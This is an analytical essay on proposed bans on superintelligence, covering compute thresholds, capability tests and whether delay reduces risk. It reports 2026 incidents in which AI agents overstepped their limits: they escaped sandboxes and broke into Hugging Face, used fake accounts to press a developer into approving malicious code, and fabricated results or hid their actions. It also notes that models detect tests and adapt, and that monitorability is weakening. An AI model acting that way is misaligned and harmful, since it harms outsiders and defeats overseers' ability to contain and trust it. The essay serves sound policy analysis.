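A precursor *resource* is a measurable input that is essential to developing superintelligence. The Home Secretary would have to list the computing capacity of specialised AI chips as one, and could add others. The draft would require large suppliers to record who receives these resources, how much they receive and, if the supplier knows it, the purpose, but it would not ban the resources themselves.

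A precursor *skill* is an ability that suggests an AI system is getting close to superintelligence. The Home Secretary would have to list four of them:

- breaking into computer systems
- manipulating people into seriously harmful acts
- obtaining enough money or credit to acquire other resources
- developing high-risk technology, such as biological weapons

A system has one of these skills only if the system can use it "independently". It can still count as independent if people help, as long as their part is nominal or they only carry out its directions. A system that told a laboratory technician what to mix could therefore qualify.

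Developers would have to take precautions against any material improvement in these precursor skills. They would have to filter their training data, avoid rewarding the skills during training, and manage other abilities that carry over to them. Many abilities could carry over, since a model that gets better at ordinary programming will often get better at hacking. Failing to take these precautions would be an offence punishable by a fine. The draft treats intentionally working to improve a precursor skill as helping to develop superintelligence, for which an individual could face life imprisonment and a company a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

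An *accelerant* is a scientific or technical goal that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or feasible. The draft covers AI systems that can do AI research at a human level by requiring the Home Secretary to list automated AI research as an accelerant. Anyone who intentionally pursued it would face the same maximum penalties as someone who built a superintelligence.

The offence applies when AI systems work with "material autonomy". A company could be guilty if its AI agents chose and ran their own experiments overnight, but not if a person approved the goals and methods before each major stage. Under the section on skills, nominal human involvement does not count. The section on accelerants has no such rule, so a researcher clicking "approve" without reading might be enough to keep the company within the law.

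### MIRI's limits on training

MIRI's treaty relies mainly on FLOP. If Anyone Builds It sets out these limits in Article IV, and its drafters call such numbers their best guesses:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No permission or oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report in advance to an international agency, which may monitor or refuse the run |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
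| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

MIRI's draft sets a separate limit on further training to address weak models that someone could easily strengthen. The limit also applies to every model that existed before the treaty, so a company could not improve an old model with another giant run. But Article IV limits each run separately, so a final text would need a rule for developers who improve one model through many small runs. The limits also do not cover better prompts or other methods that leave a model's internal numbers unchanged.

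Many models already exceed the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues put the training compute of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and that of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴. GPT-4 took more than ten times the limit in 2023. People could continue to use these models, but nobody could train new ones on that scale. The pause in the American bill begins at 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Stan, so MIRI's treaty would ban a new model trained with as much compute as gpt-oss-120B, but the American pause would not.

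Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and they think setting it too high would be much worse than setting it too low. As a result, the treaty would stop many models that are probably harmless. The treaty's proposed agency could allow exceptions, by a two-thirds vote of its council, for activities such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations.

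### What a fixed limit allows after five years

Suppose better training methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third of its previous level each year. After *t* years, a fixed compute limit would allow developers to train systems that would take 3ᵗ times the limit with today's methods. After five years, that would be 243 times the limit.

| Years from now | What a run of 10²⁴ FLOP achieves, measured in today's FLOP | Limit needed to hold capability constant |
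|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²² |
| 5 | 2.43 × 10²⁶ | 4.1 × 10²¹ |

In a little over two years, a developer could legally train a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁵ FLOP with today's methods. In the fifth year, matching the best model the treaty allows today would take less than 10²² FLOP, and the developer would not have to tell anyone about it.

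Such a run would also need very little equipment. MIRI's proposal would let people keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At their full rated speed, they would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations but only three days to perform 4.1 × 10²¹.

The threefold rate is an assumption, and a ban might change it. If researchers discover better methods mainly by running very large experiments, a limit on training would slow them down. Efficiency gains on familiar tasks may also be a poor guide to capabilities that no model has reached. But even if the compute needed for a given capability only halved each year, after five years developers could train models within a fixed limit that would take 32 times as much compute to train today.

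### Why MIRI would restrict research

The agency MIRI proposes could lower the limits, but if it had to cut them by two-thirds every year, it would soon be regulating university laboratories and small companies. Scher and colleagues therefore also propose restricting research into AI algorithms to slow the efficiency gains. If the restrictions cut the yearly improvement from threefold to 1.5-fold, a fixed limit would be about 7.6 times as permissive after five years, instead of 243 times.

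They would also restrict research that makes the treaty harder to verify, such as methods for training a large model on thousands of small, scattered groups of chips. These methods would let developers do without the large data centres that inspectors can find.

Laws against research are harder to enforce than limits on chips. Governments can shut down a data centre, but researchers can develop an idea without a large facility and share it by email. Waiting to restrict an idea until it has proved dangerous may be useless, because governments cannot make the world's programmers forget a published algorithm.

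### Overbreadth and scientific freedom

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The objection is strongest against the precursor characteristics. Scher and colleagues, who support a ban, report that current models tend to lie to users despite developers' best efforts. If the capacity to deceive humans makes a system illegal, the bill could outlaw many chatbots now in use. The ban on self-modification has a similar problem. Ganglani points out that software that automatically searches for better training settings is already a weak form of self-improvement.

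The UK draft's list of high-risk technologies also includes "vehicles" that can cause physical harm, alongside weapons and robots, and this description fits almost any van. Under a literal reading, a company that intentionally made its AI better at designing delivery vans without human direction could be guilty of facilitating superintelligence. Prosecutors are unlikely to bring such a case, but the company's lawyers would still have to warn it that its engineers could face life sentences.

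Supporters can answer that they are not trying to stop ordinary AI. According to Roll Call, Casar told reporters that the American bill would not pause all AI systems, and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. The UK draft requires the burden of its precautions to be proportionate to the risk. Before setting them, the Home Secretary must give Parliament evidence that they go no further than the threats require, and must then review that evidence at least every six months. These safeguards are useful, but they cover only the precautions, not the much graver offence of improving a precursor skill. Parliament could fix this by specifying how capable a system must be before the offence applies.

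Some people who worry about superintelligence also find the bans too blunt. Roll Call reports that Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the danger seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

A separate objection is that even a precisely worded ban on research limits scientific freedom, because it stops people from pursuing and sharing knowledge. Under the UK draft, someone accused of intentionally developing superintelligence could not argue in their defence that the work was part of research for another purpose, or that it was meant to do good. MIRI's restrictions raise the problem more directly, since they apply to ideas. Someone who invents a better training algorithm may not know whether it will be used for a chatbot, a weather forecast or a program that finds tumours.

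Scher and colleagues reply that their restrictions narrowly target research that advances towards superintelligence or undermines the agreement. They also accept that a halt would forgo some beneficial AI. "Narrowly" is optimistic because algorithms have so many uses, and Scher and colleagues themselves expect that the restrictions may expand. But gains in algorithmic efficiency are a strong argument against limiting training while leaving all research free. Either the limit would have to fall every year until it covered ordinary laboratories, or the ban would gradually stop working.

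### Capability tests as the trigger

States could instead restrict a system when tests show that it can do something dangerous. Such a rule would cover a dangerous model however little compute went into it, so better algorithms would not weaken the rule. It would not cover a large model that only forecasts the weather. According to Congress Docket, S. 2938, a US Senate bill from 2025, would create a programme in the Department of Energy for standardised and classified tests of advanced AI, including attempts to break through a model's safeguards, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. The text on Congress.wiki shows that the department would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, based on the programme's findings, within 360 days of the bill becoming law.

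The main weakness of capability tests is that they come late. Developers know roughly how many FLOP a training run will use before it starts, but they can test a model only once at least part of the training is done. By then a thief might be able to copy it. The tests can also be inconclusive. Anthropic, for example, could not tell whether its models had crossed a threshold for biological weapons. And if developers know the questions in advance, they can train a model to pass without making it safer. To guard against this, the UK draft would let inspectors test a system without its developer watching and keep the questions and detailed results secret.

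The drafts that set other limits also make some use of tests. MIRI's draft uses compute to determine which training runs need permission, but its agency could also halt a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP if monitoring revealed worrying capabilities. A dangerous model trained with less than 10²² FLOP would be subject to neither check, and efficiency gains would make such models easier to build every year. Under the British draft, the Home Secretary could order a developer to stop for up to six months at a time if a precursor skill was approaching a dangerous level, even if the developer had broken no rule. The minister would first have to consider whether a less restrictive measure would be enough.

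## Whether safety methods lag behind AI capabilities

The case for a temporary ban assumes that developers are building systems they cannot yet make safe. Safety methods would have caught up with a new system if its developers could align it to behave as intended in situations that training didn't cover, test it well enough to find any serious failure before it did harm, and secure it against theft and catastrophic misuse.

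Nobody can put a number on the gap between safety methods and AI capabilities. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability, unlike temperature, has no scale with equal steps. Safety has no such scale either, so it is unclear what "two years behind" would mean. But researchers can check whether the methods that controlled last year's models still control this year's, and the incidents of 2026 gave them many cases to examine.

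### The pace of capabilities

METR measures progress by a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, most of them in software, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

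A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold each year (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10). At that rate, if a safety team takes six months to prepare a test, the best models when it finishes will have about three times the horizon of the best models when it began.

The trend is more certain than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take over each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error that large, a horizon measured at 27 hours could be anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours.

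Progress is also uneven. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can train models intensively because a computer can check the answers. Supporters of a ban may find this worrying, because hacking is a kind of programming with easily checked results, while judging whether a system is safe is much more like scoring an argument.

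AI may now be speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave access to extensive internal data, concluded that the company's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's range is roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and METR thinks AI's own work probably accounts for most of the increase. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders largely have to trust METR's judgement.

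### The July 2026 escape at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers. An agent is a model that carries out tasks by running software itself. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran the agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet, and switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities.

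Starting on 8 July, agents bypassed the controls and reached the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold material useful for their test tasks, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of its production systems. Redwood Research, which investigated the incident with METR, counted about 1,200 agents that sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face.

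OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, eleven days after the escape began, and disclosed the incident on 21 July. It had received earlier warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI says agents had been leaving notes for one another since May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal service and shut the service down. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and the next day agents began to escape by another route.

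The agents' alignment failed in a situation their developers had not planned for. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI describes the attack as a by-product of their attempts to solve the tasks. Security also failed, because the sandbox failed to contain them. The monitoring tool worked in June, but people misjudged what it had found, so a better tool might not have helped.

Several facts limit what the incident implies. The agents were pursuing their assigned tests by forbidden means, and OpenAI's account gives no sign that they had larger ambitions. OpenAI also concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. That is reassuring about ChatGPT but less so about OpenAI's laboratories, because developers have to turn some safeguards off to measure a new model's full abilities, and they would test a much stronger system the same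 way.

The model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model it names in the attack. A rule that applied only to released models would not have covered the prototype, and a limit on the size of training runs might not have distinguished it from GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part.

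### Other incidents in 2026

Something similar happened when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case it used fake accounts to press a real software developer into approving malicious code, as XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports.

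The model misbehaved in nine of 43 runs, about 21%, which makes such behaviour common under the test conditions. AISI had given it a hacking task, open internet access and fewer safeguards than customers get, so the rate in ordinary work may be different.

The problem extends beyond two companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the agents that developers use internally. The Decoder reports that METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by fabricating results or trying to hide what they had done. This count doesn't show whether models are getting better or worse, since that would require knowing how many tasks the agents completed properly.

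*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) comes closer to giving a rate. It describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems during tests. The evaluators had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. An automated filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

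This is good evidence that serious break-ins were rare in Anthropic's records up to that point. It would be misleading to divide four by 481 million, though, because most of the transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to break into anything. The search also relied on one Claude model to recognise misconduct by others, and an earlier, smaller search had missed the transcripts that contained the fourth incident. (The case at AISI was outside the scan.)

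### When a model recognises a test

Developers judge a model's alignment largely by its behavior in tests, which works only if it behaves the same way elsewhere. OpenAI has said that its newer models can often detect when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

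The figure makes good test results much harder to interpret, though it doesn't show that the model behaved well only because it suspected a test. The model might voice the same suspicion in ordinary use, or suspect a test and act no differently. But suppose a model always behaves well when it suspects a test, and breaks a serious rule in 1% of cases when it doesn't. In 1,000 test runs, it would be unsuspecting in only about 40, and the testers would have about a 67% chance (0.99⁴⁰) of seeing no violations. The model could then break the rule about 10,000 times in a million tasks where it doesn't suspect a test.

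Better-disguised tests would help, and so would watching models while they work. Developers commonly use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning and trying to block anything harmful. However, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that in AISI's pre-release tests, many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. AISI's researchers also say that alignment "is not solved" and that developers cannot yet guarantee how their systems will behave. These statements are about present models, but they suggest that stronger ones will be harder to oversee unless developers change how they build them.

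### Evidence that safety is improving

Some safety measurements have improved a great deal. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives results from tests in a sandbox that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, the newest of the three. The more than twelvefold drop from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 shows that safety methods don't always fall further behind as models become more capable.

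The improvement is some of the best evidence against the claim that developers cannot control what they build, because it shows they can greatly reduce a known kind of failure in a short time. They may not have reduced the kinds nobody has thought to test for. Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic accepts that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models did better than Mythos 5 when they faced the scenario from AISI's incident. Training may have improved them, or they may have been more aware of the test. The difference matters a lot for stronger systems, because better training might carry over to them, but models that behave well because they suspect a test might stop doing so when they don't suspect one.

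Even a true violation rate of 3% may be too high for some purposes. According to Redwood Research, OpenAI's July experiments launched tens of thousands of agents. If 10,000 agents each faced one scenario like Anthropic's, a 3.1% rate would produce about 310 violations. Most would probably be trivial, but a single violation by a far more capable system might cause serious harm.

Developers have also held models back. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it showed more deception and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

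Opponents of a ban can reasonably say that this is how safety testing should work, since the tests found a fault and the company gave up a release in a very competitive market. Supporters can answer that OpenAI had still built a model that failed the company's own standards, and learned this only after training it. Shelving a model keeps it from the public but does not remove the dangers inside the laboratory, where July's unreleased prototype did its damage. A test that detects deception in GPT-6.1 Astra may also miss it in a system that deceives more skilfully.

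Institutions can also learn quickly. After its own incident, AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests, restricted internet access and began monitoring runs in real time. By the end of September, about two months after it publicly reported the incident, it could resume most of its work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). But in October the institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that progress in capabilities had outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, and that risks were now appearing earlier, while models were still in development.

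### What the low risk ratings rest on

Anthropic has repeatedly judged the risk of catastrophe from its own models to be small. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk that misaligned models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". The company's August 2026 *Risk Report* rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, one step up from "very low" in February.

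Outside reviewers have broadly accepted the ratings but criticised the reasons given for them. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's February conclusion that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but thought the argument's evidence inadequate. The argument relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. The survey had too small a sample and too few answer options, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". METR was persuaded mainly by other evidence that the model could not automate research in key fields.

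In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed the August rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but redacted nothing.

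If a model gets a low risk rating only because it is too weak to cause a catastrophe, the rating is little evidence that more capable successors will be safe. Low ratings that rested on tested alignment and strong containment would be much better evidence that safety methods were keeping pace with capabilities. Anthropic acknowledges, as a limit of its assessment, that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

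### Whether anyone can predict the danger point

Supporters of a ban often argue that nobody can tell in advance which model will be the first truly dangerous one. Capability forecasts give this argument some support. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, now of METR, predicted that the best time horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. In February, Anthropic released a model with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 66. By March, Cotra considered her January forecast much too conservative and expected more than 100 hours, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR's November figure for public models was up to 27 hours, close to her January forecast. The comparison is loose because METR had changed the tasks in the meantime, but Cotra's revision shows how much an expert's expectations can change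 in a few weeks.

Experts were also surprised by how much AI sped up research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Even telling whether a model has already crossed a threshold can be difficult. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which is met when AI makes capabilities advance twice as fast as before. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), thinks it already has, based on METR's assessment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models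 had crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The opposing argument is that capabilities follow a fairly steady trend. Reanalysis gives a similar doubling time for the length of tasks models can complete, and a government could use it to estimate roughly when models will manage a month-long task. But the trend can't be used to determine what length of task is dangerous, or whether a model that can complete it will be aligned.

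Tests could make prediction unnecessary if they were very reliable, because developers could then build each model, examine it and stop if it was dangerous. Suppose there were a 1% chance each year that a new model would cause a global catastrophe if released, and that tests caught nine in ten such models. The remaining risk would be 0.1% a year, ten times the British regulator's limit of 1 in 10,000. The tests would meet that limit only if they missed no more than one dangerous model in a hundred.

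To be 95% confident that a test misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, testers would have to see it catch about 300 in a row, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. They can't do this for superintelligence, because they don't have 300 dangerous superintelligences to test. Researchers can deliberately train ordinary models to misbehave and see whether their tests catch them. Anthropic draws on this sort of experience in its risk report, but concludes from it only that severe hidden misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is "somewhat unlikely" in its current models. A superintelligence might misbehave in ways that no practice model does, and might be better at hiding it.

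### The claim a prohibition needs

"AI is dangerous" can mean that current models are dangerous, that future ones will be, or that nobody can tell in advance which ones will be. Each claim has different evidence behind it and would justify a different response.

Current models have done damage, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, but they have not caused a catastrophe. Anthropic and METR both consider a catastrophe unlikely from the models they examined. The case for banning superintelligence does not depend on current models being catastrophically dangerous. If they were, such a ban would be the wrong remedy because it would leave them in use.

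The evidence from 2026 does not establish a capability level above which AI systems would be catastrophic. If states knew of such a level, they would have a very strong case for prohibiting systems above it, and they could let developers work freely up to a limit set just below it. The evidence does show that today's alignment sometimes fails under pressure and that oversight is getting harder. A much stronger system built with the same methods could plausibly fail in the same way with far worse results, but better methods might prevent this.

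A ban requires both a serious possibility that some stronger system would cause a catastrophe and the lack of a reliable way to identify that system before it does harm. Uncertainty alone is not enough. The second condition has strong support, since models recognise some tests and Anthropic may or may not have crossed the threshold. The first depends more on judgement because no one has observed such a system.

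Someone who accepts both parts could still prefer to build slightly stronger models one at a time and stop at the first sign of serious trouble. This could work if danger grows gradually and people act on the signs. AISI stopped its riskiest tests after one bad incident, but OpenAI had warnings in May, June and early July, and restarted its tests the day before the agents escaped.

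## Whether delay would reduce the risk

Developers may be building systems they can't make safe, as the incidents of 2026 suggest, but it doesn't follow that waiting would help. The case for delay needs four premises:

1. A failure with superintelligence could be impossible to undo.
2. People would use the time gained to make AI safer.
3. The halt would bind everyone able to build such a system.
4. The reduction in risk would be worth more than the benefits people gave up while they waited.

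Two philosophers reached different conclusions on this argument early in 2026. Joe Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, thinks a wiser and better coordinated world would hold back superintelligence for several years, and that real governments might manage a delay of at least a few years. He works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity. Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calculates that people alive today would often do best with a short delay or none. His conclusion surprised many readers because he had done much to draw attention to the danger.

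### Whether a failure could be undone

Most technologies become safe partly because people learn from accidents. After a plane crash, investigators look for the fault and airlines fix the other planes. Nobody could do this after a superintelligence had killed everyone or taken permanent control. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive the wars, pandemics and economic upheaval that AI might cause as a tool under human control. They treat loss of control separately because humanity might not get a second attempt.

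Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, compares superintelligence with the atomic bomb in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, some of the scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead. Browne says AI scientists have produced no such reassurance, and adds that a bomb cannot copy itself, improve itself or resist being switched off. The physicists, however, had a well-tested theory for their calculation, and AI researchers have nothing like it. The missing calculation is therefore a sign of ignorance more than of danger, but the premise requires only that an irreversible failure be possible.

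Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone. That would be much better than extinction, though the survivors might permanently lose any say over their future.

Bostrom's main objection is that waiting also has irreversible results. Someone who dies of cancer during a ban cannot benefit from a cure found afterwards. Supporters can reply that a government can decide to wait and change its mind next year, but may not be able to reverse the launch of a superintelligence. This reply holds only if governments can end the ban, and he fears that a brief moratorium would become permanent.

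### What researchers would do with the time

Safety researchers may need the systems that a ban would forbid. Bostrom argues that until those systems exist, researchers can only study weaker models and develop methods they hope will carry over. Once a system is ready but not yet deployed, they can probe it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to speed up their work. He expects rapid progress at that point, a "safety windfall", followed by slower progress as researchers run out of easy problems.

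In the scenarios he works through, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after the system exists, and 25% a year for the year after that. This would cut the risk by almost half in about 16 months. At 5% a year, one of the rates he assumes for the time before the system exists, the same reduction would take nearly 13 years. He therefore suggests an approach of "swift to harbor, slow to berth", in which developers move quickly towards the capability and then pause briefly before deploying it.

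These rates are assumptions, and MIRI's researchers dispute the thinking behind them. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a mistake. If they are right, the system that would teach researchers the most would also be the most dangerous to have in a lab. OpenAI's prototype did its damage during a test in July 2026, before deployment.

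Researchers also have more to learn from existing models, which would stay in use under MIRI's draft. The inner workings of these models are still poorly understood, and Scher and colleagues say that users can still get round their safeguards by how they word requests. Studying these problems would probably occupy safety researchers for the first years of a ban. The objection would grow stronger later, if researchers had learned what they could from old models and still did not know whether the lessons applied to new ones.

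Carlsmith puts most of his hope in AI systems that do alignment research themselves, because human researchers are few and slow. A ban designed to allow this research would have to give safety researchers access to capable AI and plenty of chips. But MIRI's draft is meant to prevent AI that can automate research, since a system that could speed up safety work could also speed up capabilities work.

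This disagreement depends on whether any AI is both good enough to do useful alignment research and weak enough for people to control. Skeptics think a system able to solve the hard parts would already be too dangerous to trust. Its work would also be hard to check, because a computer can't check an argument that a superintelligence is safe the way it can check a program. But researchers could use AI for more routine work, such as running experiments and searching for failures, and a year of delay would then yield more than a year of work by people alone.

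Carlsmith writes that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI think people are not currently intelligent enough to solve alignment, so they want scientists to use the time to find ways to make researchers smarter first. Carlsmith expects biological methods to take more than a decade, because scientists would have to develop them, apply them, and then wait for the enhanced people to do the research. Emulating a human brain in a computer might eventually be faster, but he thinks success is still far off and cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on it. He also thinks it would be a serious mistake to abandon alignment research and rely entirely on an international ban.

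A ban might need to last only a few years if AI can safely do much of the research, but MIRI's researchers want to be ready to wait for decades.

### Whether everyone would stop

If only careful developers stop, less careful ones take the lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China agreed to pause but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably reach the same point in a couple of years. They conclude that a halt must cover all countries, while opponents conclude that it should not begin.

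Carlsmith thinks this race may be closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, as people often describe it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, while in a stag hunt, each side prefers to cooperate as long as it expects the other to do the same. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first and 60% if its rival does, so you have reason to race if the rival is racing. But if both hold back, the eventual chance of extinction falls to 10%. Racing when the rival has stopped would therefore raise the risk to your own people by 40 percentage points, and winning may not be worth that.

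On these numbers, a treaty would mainly have to convince each government that the other had stopped, rather than overcome a constant temptation to cheat. However, Carlsmith cautions that a leader who thinks the risk is negligible will race regardless. Browne says no state has an interest in AI that nobody can control, but a government could accept this and still believe its own engineers would keep control.

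Better algorithms make a secret project more dangerous each year. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If the leading developer paused, a secret project with a tenth of its compute could match it after about 3.3 halvings, or a little over two years. A project with a hundredth of the compute would need about four and a half years. A ban would probably slow algorithmic progress by limiting experiments, although AI that does research could speed it up.

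Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could control enough of the world's chips to be reasonably confident, for at least a few years, that nobody was building a system able to end the world. He is much less sure this would work for decades, because countries can't easily check each other for secret work on algorithms.

He also worries about how an international body would approve new systems. To judge whether an American system was safe, the body's staff might need to know exactly how the system worked. If any of them passed the details to Beijing, a covert Chinese project could use them, and the ban would not last as long. A national regulator has an easier job, since it can examine one company's secrets without working for a competitor.

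### The build-up of chips and ideas

A ban on training might also allow chips and better algorithms to accumulate that could later be used to train a more powerful system. Suppose the ban lasted five years, and each year the world's stock of AI chips doubled and better algorithms tripled what each operation could achieve. The stock of chips would grow 32-fold and algorithmic efficiency 243-fold. A developer that then used the same share of the world's chips as before, for the same length of time, could carry out a training run equivalent to one almost 7,800 times larger than before the ban.

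Such a jump would skip the intermediate models that developers and governments might have learned from. Bostrom lists this jump among the ways a pause could backfire. In the worst case he describes, the pause lasts until dangerous models can run on consumer hardware, and then nobody can govern them.

Governments could reduce the build-up or release it slowly. Under MIRI's proposed controls on chips and research, both should accumulate more slowly than in the example. Authorities could also raise the limits in steps and require evidence of safety at each one. Carlsmith prefers this approach and warns against imagining a single pause after which the race resumes. Raising the limits in steps would not help if the ban collapsed, because developers who no longer obeyed the authorities would have no reason to follow the steps.

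Even if the jump occurred, delay would be harmful on balance only if the jump added more risk than the safety work done in the meantime removed. That could happen if the ban slowed safety research more than capabilities research, but having more time would not usually have that effect.

### Bostrom's case for a short wait

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom thinks that a safe superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing, and that a year of delay would therefore deprive many of these people of far more than the few years they might otherwise have had. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have a risky operation now or wait for a better surgeon. Waiting may be wise, but the patient could die before the operation.

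He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live, and that a successful launch would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and so a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

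He then lets the decision-maker wait while safety research reduces the danger by a constant proportion each year. These are some of the delays that maximise life expectancy in his basic model:

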